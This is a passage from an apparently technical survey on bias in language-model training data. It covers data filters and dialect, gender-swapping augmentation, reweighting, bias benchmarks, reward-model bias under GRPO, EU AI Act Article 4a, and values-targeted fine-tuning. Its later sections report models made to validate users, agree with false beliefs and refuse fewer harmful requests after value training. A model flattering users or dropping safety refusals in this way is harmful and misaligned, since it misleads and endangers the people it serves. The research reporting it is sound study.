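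Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they made a trained GPT-2 less toxic instead of filtering a corpus. One technique multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They blame the labels used to define toxicity. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity.

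Quality filters have biases too. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, but each effect was modest. Scores rose by one percentage point for every 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a degree, and the demographic factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

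Many filters may treat groups differently because the groups write about different topics. Lucy and colleagues found that a widely used set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% from counsellors' sites. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many shop pages consist of pictures and product names, so the rules can remove more of jewellers' pages without being designed to discriminate against them.

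### Sixteen filters on one dialect

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used texts from RedPajama-v2 that a dialect model had labelled as African American Language (AAL) and an equal number it had labelled White-aligned, all with a probability of at least 80%. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Two of the other three had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given the demographics of its editors.

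The experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. In C4, the native speakers found AAL features in less than a third of the texts above that 80% threshold. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts labelled AAL were something else, and a filter that marked down a list of rappers' names was working correctly. The texts labelled AAL were also about a third shorter on average, and some quality filters favour longer texts.

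A second test used transcripts of recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets, and only one of these three sources relied on the dialect model. Eleven of the filters favoured the conversations, which are the best examples of everyday AAL. So these filters seem to respond at least as much to the kind of text as to the dialect's grammar.

### Do filters remove women?

Stranisci and Hardmeier asked whether filters meant to reduce harm also remove mentions of particular groups. They surveyed 55 technical reports to see which filters developers use, then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They sorted the people mentioned by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

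| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
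| Quality, modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

All five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, though the difference was tiny for Perspective. The two quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher overall rate.

However, filtering has only a small effect on the corpus's gender imbalance, almost all of which existed beforehand. C4's blocklist reduces women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, and the stricter quality filter raises it to 24.7%.

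The content that filters remove may matter more than the amount. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. A developer may be happy to lose those pages. But "married to", which has nothing to do with hatred, was one of the five entries that most often triggered the HateBase list.

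A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also covered transgender people. The researchers examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The comparison leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged, so these are not removal rates for the web as a whole.

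Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. But the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters probably do better on ordinary text.

### The case for filtering, and what a fairer filter needs

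The web contains a lot of pornography and abuse, much of it about the groups these researchers worry about. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 documents that C4's blocklist had removed and that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", only 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Keeping the removed documents would have given the corpus more text about gay people, but much of it would have been pornography or insults. Deas and colleagues likewise found that the blocklist lowered the share of AAL texts that their annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate. A filter can thus improve how a corpus portrays a group while reducing how much the group appears in it.

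This also means that equal removal rates are the wrong target. Suppose 10% of the pages that mention women are pornographic, and 2% of the pages that mention men. A perfect filter for pornography would remove women's pages at five times the rate. The fairer comparison is between rates of error on harmless text:

*p*(flagged | harmless, group A) = *p*(flagged | harmless, group B)

None of these studies measures that on a representative sample of web text. Doing so would require people who know the dialect to label harmless and harmful pages for each group. Even they might disagree, since three native speakers of AAL could not agree on what counts as a stereotype.

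The filter would have to account for how a writer uses a word. A blocklist can't do this, and Dodge and colleagues advise against using one on web text. A classifier can do better if its training examples include reclaimed slurs, medical pages and arguments about same-sex marriage, all labeled as harmless. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each word list flags different groups and to consult members of those groups. The Dolma team did part of this by testing its toxicity classifier on several English dialects, but few other developers have.

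Such tests must identify which group a text comes from, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would amount to invasive surveillance. A developer could avoid most of this by using a modest test set from people who volunteer their writing and report their own demographics, because only the test set needs labels, not the whole corpus.

Even a filter that passed would not give a corpus much more everyday AAL, because transcripts of natural conversation are rare online.

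## How data are changed to reduce bias, and what reaches the model

To correct a corpus that lacks mentions of female surgeons or examples of everyday African American Language, a developer has to change sentences, give some documents more weight, or add new documents. Most of the research concerns gender, which English marks with a handful of short words that software can find and replace.

### Swapping the gender of a sentence

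Counterfactual data augmentation gives the model a second version of a text with the demographic terms swapped. On the Keller notice, the steps look like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the gendered terms | "Dr Maria Keller runs the chemistry lab…; parents can reach **her** on 555-0142. **She** warns **her** pupils…" |
| Swap each for its usual partner | "Dr Maria Keller runs the chemistry lab…; parents can reach **his** on 555-0142. **He** warns **his** pupils…" |
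| Repair the grammar | "…parents can reach **him** on 555-0142. He warns his pupils…" |
| Repair the name | "Dr **Martin** Keller runs the chemistry lab…" |

Swapping gendered words one for one goes wrong with "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Rewriting History* with a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules about the neighbouring words, so that "her" becomes "him" after verbs such as "gave" and "his" in most other places. Their program also swaps "black" and "white", so it has to leave phrases like "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged. It does not change names, so it would leave "Maria" next to male pronouns.

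The developer then has to decide what to do with the swapped copy. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, describe three options. Two-sided augmentation trains on the original and the copy, one-sided augmentation trains on the copy alone, and counterfactual data substitution replaces some of the originals at random. Their effects differ a lot. This is what each would do to the pronouns in the earlier invented corpus, including the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "she" and "nurse":

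| Training text | "She" among all pronouns | "She" near "nurse" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| Original and swapped copies | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Swapped copies only | 60% | 20% | −1.58 |
| Half the documents swapped at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |

Training on the copies alone reverses the stereotype, so it is useful only as a short correction to a model that has already learned the original pattern. Keeping both versions doubles the text. Substitution keeps the corpus the same size but deletes half of the true statements about who did what, including some of the rare ones about women who run chemistry labs.

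### Where swapping breaks

A perfect swap removes every association with gender, including those that ought to exist. "She is seven months pregnant" becomes "He is seven months pregnant", and "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes false. A developer can exempt words like "pregnant", but medicine contains many subtler cases, such as a dose or a risk estimate that differs between the sexes.

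Demir and colleagues give some idea of how common such cases are. They built 2,582 pairs of user requests that differ only in gender or race, and had a language model label each pair under a policy written with domain experts. In 379 pairs (15%), a correct answer should depend on the difference, and in another 466 (18%), it reasonably could. These are requests to an assistant, so the shares in a web corpus may be quite different.

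Swapping gender takes more changes in languages with grammatical gender. To change the nurse's gender in "The nurse is tired; the doctor called her", a program only has to replace "her" with "him". In Spanish, "La enfermera está cansada; el médico la llamó" becomes "El enfermero está cansado; el médico lo llamó", which changes the article, noun, adjective and pronoun. The program must also leave the article before "médico" unchanged. Researchers have built swapping tools for such languages, but the tools depend on a good parser, which many languages lack.

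Ethnicity is even harder to swap because it has no equivalent of "he" and "she". Swapping "black" and "white" covers only one contrast, and only where the writer states it. The nurse never states her background in her forum post about singing her grandmother's fado. If a program replaced "Portuguese" with "Polish" elsewhere in her posts, the result would be a Polish family with a Portuguese musical tradition.

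### Rewriting the swapped sentence

Swapping gendered words alone can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because the swapped sentences are unlike the ones it learned from. Parihar and colleagues try to avoid this with Context-CDA, a method in which a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrases the swapped sentences with more context. "The nurse said he was tired" might become "After a double shift on the ward, the nurse said he was tired and went to find some coffee."

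The smaller model that they want to correct may struggle with such text, so they remove the sentences about which it is most uncertain. They sample *n* rephrasings of each sentence, group those that imply one another, and calculate the semantic entropy

SE(*x*) ≈ −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*Cⱼ* | *x*)

where *Cⱼ* is the group that contains rephrasing *j*, and *p* is the total probability of that group. If nearly all the rephrasings mean the same thing, the entropy is close to zero. They discard the sentences with the highest entropy, for example the top 30%, and fine-tune on the rest.

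Parihar and colleagues report less bias than with plain swapping, and no loss of language ability, in five models. The largest of these had about a billion parameters, and the method may work less well on models as capable as the larger model that rewrites the text. That larger model can also add its own stereotypes. For example, it might give the male nurse a rugby injury and the female nurse a crying toddler, which would leave the stories stereotyped even though the pronouns are balanced.

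### Reweighting and adding text

Reweighting changes how much each document counts, either by repeating it or by multiplying its loss, without changing its text. The weight for a group is its target share divided by its current share. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that women received 21% of the mentions in their web samples, so a developer who wanted 50% would give those mentions a weight of 0.5/0.21, or about 2.4, and mentions of men a weight of 0.5/0.79, or about 0.63.

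This improves coverage but does nothing about associations. In the invented corpus, raising "she" from 40% to 50% of all pronouns also raises it from 80% to 86% of those near "nurse". An occurrence of "she" is still exactly six times as likely as an occurrence of "he" to be near the word. To remove the association, the developer has to weight each combination of group *g* and word *w* separately:

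weight(*g*, *w*) = *p*(*g*) / *p*(*g* | *w*)

Here "she" near "nurse" gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and "he" near "nurse" gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The model then trains three times as much on the same few male nurses, which makes it more likely to memorise their details.

When a group has very little text in the data, reweighting mostly repeats bad examples. About 0.07% of C4 documents are labeled as African American Language, so raising their share to 1% would take about 14 copies of each. Deas and colleagues showed that many of these documents are search terms, lyrics or advertisers' imitations.

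New text avoids the repetition, but a developer would need a great deal of it. One per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 59 billion tokens, or about 5 million hours of recorded speech if conversation runs at 200 tokens a minute. One per cent of its midtraining mix would take about 83,000 hours, which a well-funded project could collect from paid, consenting speakers. Midtraining therefore looks like the better place for new text.

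### A causal test of pronouns in pretraining

Changing a corpus to reduce bias is worthwhile only if it changes the model. Many studies count how often two terms occur together in a corpus and check whether the model also links them. This can't show that the counts cause the model's behaviour, because documents that call nurses "she" probably also contain more female names and more descriptions of kindness, and a model could learn the stereotype from any of these.

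Nadkarni and colleagues tested the cause directly by changing the pronouns and repeating part of pretraining. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. Bias is the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit the occupational stereotype and pronouns that go against it.

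The team picked a point early in training and selected the pairs that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun but wrong with the other. They searched the stretch of training data just before that point for documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs. They changed every stereotypical pronoun in those documents to the opposite gender, whether or not it referred to the person with that job. They then returned the model to its state at the start of the stretch and retrained it on the same documents in the same order. They did this three times, and also retrained on the unchanged text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

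| Model and stereotype | Selected pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, male jobs | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, female jobs | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, male jobs | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, female jobs | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, and more in the smaller model, which was initially more biased. This is good evidence that pronouns near occupations are one cause of the stereotype, since changing less than 1% of the tokens had a visible effect. Stella Biderman and colleagues had earlier swapped pronouns late in the pretraining of a different model family, and their result also supports this conclusion.

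The swap did not remove all of the bias, and Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is not its only cause. They left names and words such as "mother" unchanged, along with all the data the model had been trained on before the stretch they edited. Their experiments on factual knowledge had a similar result. For example, removing every document that contained both "France" and "Paris" from a stretch of training data made a model less likely to learn the fact linking them during that stretch, but accuracy on such facts stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple guessing baseline.

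The experiment also covers very little of training, only 500 steps for the small model and 150 for the larger one. If a developer edited only such a short stretch, the effect would probably fade as the model later trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. With 18 selected pairs, a single pair changes the accuracy by almost six points, so the result for the larger model is less certain. The edit doesn't produce a balanced corpus either, because it makes nearly everyone in the affected documents the same gender.

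### Bias benchmarks disagree

Most other evidence for these methods comes from two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both pair a stereotypical sentence with a similar one that goes against the stereotype, and measure how often the model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. The ideal score is 50%, but a model could reach it while strongly favoring one sentence in every pair, as long as it favored the stereotypical one in half of them.

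Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, ran counterfactual augmentation on four models as a baseline for a method of their own, using StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences as the training data. These are the gender scores before and after:

| Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6% → 63.7% | 59.2% → 59.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 65.3% → 67.1% | 59.2% → 59.9% |
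| Mistral 7B | 69.8% → 52.0% | 63.0% → 58.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% → 69.1% | 60.3% → 40.1% |

The corrected Llama model still favored the stereotype in more than two thirds of cases on StereoSet, but it favored the opposite of the stereotype in 60% of cases on CrowS-Pairs. A developer would conclude from StereoSet that the correction was far too weak and from CrowS-Pairs that it went too far.

The augmented models also scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher on StereoSet's measure of language ability, which seems to contradict the worry that swapping damages that ability. But Liu and colleagues had trained them on sentences from the same benchmark, so the scores may have risen only because the models had learned its style.

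Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, investigated why the two benchmarks disagree. Across a set of older models, some already corrected for bias, the gender scores had a correlation of only 0.325, too weak to distinguish from chance. Some items were faulty. One "gender" pair compared a young grandfather with an old one, and another had the model choose between "the most caring person" and "the most hate person". Repairing or deleting such items raised the correlation to 0.447.

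The benchmarks also test different things. StereoSet's gender items are mostly about personality, such as whether men are brutes, while those in CrowS-Pairs are mostly about behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar balanced the kinds of stereotype in each, the correlation rose to 0.667. The benchmarks therefore disagree partly because a model can show one kind of stereotype more strongly than another. Small samples also add noise. CrowS-Pairs had 210 gender items before the repairs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The changes in the GPT-2 models' scores are well within that margin.

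### From benchmark scores to discrimination in use

A bigger problem is that a low score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves when someone uses it to sort job applications. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of older models such as BERT. Most found that word associations inside a pretrained model were poor predictors of biased behaviour after fine-tuning for a task. One found the opposite, and some researchers attribute the conflict to mismatched measures.

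Sivakumar and colleagues therefore used one measure throughout. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they compared how often a model chose that occupation when the sentence had a male pronoun and when it had a female one. They made this comparison using the model's raw probabilities and again after prompting it with a question. Across four larger models, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94.

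The correlation shows that the same occupations keep the same stereotypes, but it doesn't measure changes in their strength. In sentences where grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, giving Llama 3 8B three worked examples reduced average bias from 27.7% to 5.6%. In ambiguous sentences, it stayed at about 46%. The test also used the same benchmark before and after prompting. The study is therefore good evidence that stereotypes persist after prompting, but not that StereoSet predicts how a model would treat applicants. To find that out, a developer has to test the model on the task itself.

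### Bias from later training

The effects of changing the pretraining corpus also have to last through post-training. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to leave most of a model's stereotypes in place. Sivakumar and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between the occupational biases of the Mistral and Falcon base models and those of their tuned versions, although tuning made the biases somewhat weaker. If biases persist, corrections made in the corpus may persist too. Liu and colleagues provide some direct support for this, having found that changes that reduced bias in a base model still reduced it when transferred to the instruction-tuned version.

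Reinforcement learning can add bias back. Demir and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people. They then trained it with GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Helpfulness improved, but the answers to otherwise identical requests diverged by race and gender. The gap also grew on DiscrimEval, a test that asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

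The reward model was partly responsible. The team gave it the same answer under two prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. It scored the answer higher under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74% of the time. A constant preference of this kind has no effect on GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt:

advantageᵢ = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

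Adding the same amount to every *r* changes nothing. But the reward model also scored each answer slightly higher with the prompt the model had written it for, a bonus that averaged about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Because this bonus differs between answers, training teaches the model to tailor its answers to each group.

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The most successful took the answers written for one group, swapped the demographic words, and compared their scores with those of the other group's answers under a single prompt. It slowed the growth of bias but did not return it to its starting level. Another remedy, which pushed the model to predict the same next token for both groups, did well on forced-choice tests but much worse when language models judged the model's free-form answers, a weakness that a developer using only multiple-choice benchmarks would have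 missed.

The stereotypes that reinforcement learning brought out may have come from pretraining, since the base model had learned from ordinary text and only the fine-tuning conversations were free of people. But the experiment suggests that developers should examine the preference data behind their reward models as carefully as the pretraining corpus.

### Measuring unfairness takes sensitive data

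A developer can swap pronouns without knowing anything about real people, but testing a filter for fairness requires such knowledge. For example, to check whether a filter wrongly removes harmless posts by Muslim writers, the developer needs to know which writers are Muslim. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) treats this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

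The clash is limited because gender is not one of the GDPR's special categories. A developer who counts mentions of women still needs a legal basis for using personal data, but not one of the exceptions for special-category data.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

Until 2026, the exception for bias correction in the EU's AI Act covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as certain hiring tools. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which widened the exception, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that harmful bias can also come from those who use high-risk systems and from other systems and models, and gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits.

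The new Article 4a therefore covers providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of any AI system or model, including developers of general language models. They may process special-category data only "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Unless the processing is part of the duties of a high-risk system's provider, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

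The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets six further conditions. For the developer who wants to test a filter on posts by Muslim writers, they would probably work out like this:

| Condition | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The developer must first consider whether invented posts would reveal the same errors |
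| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | Nobody can use the labels to personalise a product |
| Strict, documented access under confidentiality | Only named staff can open the labelled posts |
| No transfer to or access by other parties | An outside auditor apparently can't repeat the test on the same posts |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | The developer can't keep the set to test next year's filter |
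| A written record of why the data were necessary | A regulator can check the reasoning later |

Swapped sentences are synthetic data, so under the first condition a developer who can find a bias with pairs like those of Demir and colleagues has no grounds for collecting people's real ethnicity. Article 4a matters more where synthetic text is a poor substitute for real data, as with dialects. The bans on sharing and keeping the data protect the people in the test set, but they make it harder for outsiders to verify that a developer has corrected a bias.

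Europe's data protection authorities had reservations about widening the exception. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, issued a joint opinion. Mondaq reports that they supported making the Act easier to apply but warned that this must not lower the protection of personal data. According to the National Law Review, they wanted to keep the requirement that processing under the exception be strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

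The final text meets most of these requests because it applies the strict-necessity test and all six conditions to everyone it covers. Its scope is still broad, since almost any serious bias in a language model could negatively affect somebody's fundamental rights. Much will therefore depend on how strictly regulators interpret "necessary".

Article 4a permits developers of general language models to look for bias but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028. A developer who tests filters on volunteers' writing can rely on their explicit consent, which the GDPR allows separately, instead of the exception in Article 4a.

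## Small fine-tuning datasets written to teach chosen values

Swapping pronouns can weaken a stereotype, but it doesn't teach a model what to answer when somebody asks what makes a person beautiful. A developer who wants a particular kind of answer can write some examples and train on them. A values-targeted dataset is a small fine-tuning set, written or selected to show conduct that follows values the developer has stated in advance. It differs from two other common ways of shaping a model's answers:

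| Method | What the developer supplies | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Values-targeted dataset | A question and one answer that shows the value | Training makes answers of this kind more likely |
| Preference dataset | A question and two answers, ranked by people (or by another model) | Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other |
| Written rule in a prompt | An instruction such as "Treat beauty as subjective" | Nothing permanent; the effect ends when the instruction goes |

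Developers can also put value-laden documents into pretraining or midtraining, but a fine-tuning set needs far less text.

### PALMS: teaching values with 80 answers

The method comes from OpenAI. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried it on GPT-3, which at that time simply continued whatever text it received. Their process has seven steps:

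1. Choose sensitive topics. They picked eight, including health, relationships and terrorism.
2. State a position on each.
3. Write questions.
4. Write answers that follow the positions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Evaluate it on new questions.
7. Repeat, adding examples where the model did badly.

This is how a position on beauty became a training text:

| Stage | Content |
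|---|---|
| Position | Oppose unhealthy standards of beauty; support the view that attractiveness is subjective |
| Question | "What makes a person beautiful?" |
| Outline for the writer | What people find beautiful depends on their preferences, though some qualities are more widely preferred |
| Answer | Standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Some people look at facial features, some at personality, and others at body shape |

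The model trained only on the question and the answer, so it had to learn the position from how the answer treated the subject. In the loss formula, question tokens had a weight *mₜ* of 0.1 and answer tokens a weight of 1.

The dataset had 80 answers of 40 to 340 words each, or at most 27,200 words in total. Ten of the questions targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. The model's output was no better than her samples and seemed more biased, so the team hired a professional writer.

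Solaiman and Dennison's minimum of 80 examples is weak evidence of how many examples a value needs. They chose it after small trials in which punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question levelled off at around 60 examples, and none of those measures concerns values.

### What changed in GPT-3

Any well-edited text might improve a model's answers, so the team also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the dataset's answers. They used eight model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared the models in three ways. Human raters scored from 1 to 5 how well answers matched the stated positions, without knowing which model had written them. The Perspective classifier scored the same answers for toxicity. The team also recorded the word that each model used most often to describe various groups of people.

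The test had 40 questions, five per topic, and each model answered each question three times. These are the average human ratings for the largest model:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics, including beauty | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| Average of all eight topics | 2.88 | 3.92 |

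Ratings improved more in larger models. Toxicity also fell, and the control models scored between the base models and the values-targeted ones. With only 15 answers per topic, a small gain like the one on terrorism could easily be noise, but the overall improvement is substantial. Even so, an average answer can contain a serious mistake. When a question described a teacher abusing a child, the trained model's answer identified the abuse and included a suggestion to tell the police, but it also included advice that the child be grateful for having a choice.

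The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model had generalised from its few examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on pretraining text that already showed the desired attitudes. If so, the method should work less well for a culture that the pretraining corpus barely covers.

The control is weaker than it looks because its passages were ordinary prose, while the values-targeted set and the test both consisted of questions and answers. The control models were therefore not trained to answer questions calmly and to the point, and some of the values-targeted models' gain may come from that training rather than from the values. A better control would use 80 equally polished answers that took either no position or the opposite position.

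Capabilities hardly changed. Of 18 scores on tests of arithmetic, trivia and language, 11 moved by less than one percentage point (the team counted 12 in its summary). The largest drop was 2.1 points, on adding six-digit numbers.

The results on stereotypes were mixed. These were the most common descriptive words in some of the models:

| Group | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 175 billion | Supremacist | Canadians |
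| Muslims | 175 billion | Brotherhood | Heterosexual |
| Muslims | 125 million | Brotherhood | Terrorism |
| Women | 1.3 billion | Actress | Tomboy |
| Jewish people | 760 million | Spaces | Intelligence |

Solaiman and Dennison judged the trained models more neutral on the whole, but acknowledged that new biases had replaced some of the old ones. A single top word is a noisy measure, because it may be only slightly ahead of the second. Even so, it seems a model can learn to give a careful answer about beauty and still complete a sentence with a stereotype.

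### Values in ordinary fine-tuning data

Developers teach models values even when they aren't trying to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on two popular general-purpose datasets, saving copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Two datasets that were not written to teach a view on immigration changed the stance of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in different ways. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the neutral share of its responses by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration.

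Preference data usually had less effect afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values. People may have ranked one above the other for being clearer or more complete. There were exceptions, including one training method that raised support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, training on them could change the model's stance.

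### Training on one value at a time

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used this contrast to build datasets for 15 traits, such as empathy, honesty, privacy and creativity. It included deception and violence to test the effect on safety.

The team pooled four existing preference datasets, without writing any new answers, and had a Mistral model list the values that each answer expressed. To build the honesty set, for example, they kept every pair in which exactly one answer expressed honesty and made that answer the preferred one, reversing the ranking if the original raters had rejected it. The sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

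They then trained eight versions of three open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

Here *x* is the question, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the other one. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point. The formula rewards only a widening gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so qualities they share have little effect. The model learns from every difference between them, so if honest answers also tend to be longer or gentler, it learns to write that way too.

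The labels were decent for most values and poor for a few. Three people judged each of 100 examples per value, choosing from the target value and three decoys. On average, at least one of the three chose the target value in 77% of examples, but this ranged from 99% for violence to 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot. A larger Llama model confirmed 81% of the labels, compared with 29% for a similar number of random guesses.

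To see what the models had learned, the team had them write about political issues and counted how often the target value appeared. Averaging their figures over the models of each kind gives:

| Method | Base models | Models with post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Prompt only | 1.6% | 34.4% |
| Training only | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Both | 24.1% | 39.2% |

In a model that already followed instructions, a sentence in the prompt produced nearly all of the effect. Training mattered much more in base models, which did not follow the prompt until they were fine-tuned. However, the same Mistral model labelled both the training data and the output, so if its labels misrepresented a value, output that reproduced the error would have counted as a success.

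Most values brought others with them. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely moved, but other behaviour did:

- Every one of the 15 values made the models more likely to validate the user and use empathetic language.
- Training for humour led a Mistral model to claim more often that it had a physical body.
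- Empathy, honesty and legality made models refuse more harmful requests, while deception and violence made them refuse fewer.
- Creativity reduced refusals even more than deception or violence did.

Arora and colleagues measured these side effects with the training and the prompt combined. Since the prompt had a much larger effect than the training in post-trained models, it may also have caused many of their side effects. Reversed rankings could be another cause, because about half of the creativity pairs rewarded an answer that the original raters had rejected, and some of those answers may have been unsafe. Reversed rankings can't be the whole explanation, though, because more than half of the honesty pairs were also reversed, yet targeting honesty increased refusals.

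*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors, particularly when the user stated a false belief. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, the researchers had used GPT-4 to rewrite existing answers in a warmer tone. Developers who teach a model kindness should therefore also test its accuracy. Fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad conduct can do even wider damage.

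Training data can limit such spillover by also specifying what should stay the same. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a method that asks a model to rate the importance of 594 behaviours and attitudes. The training set then gives a rating of 1 to everything associated with one target value and repeats the model's own ratings for the rest. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged existing moral datasets and found that mixing in ordinary tasks during training helps protect other abilities.

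### A dataset of Sri Lankan values

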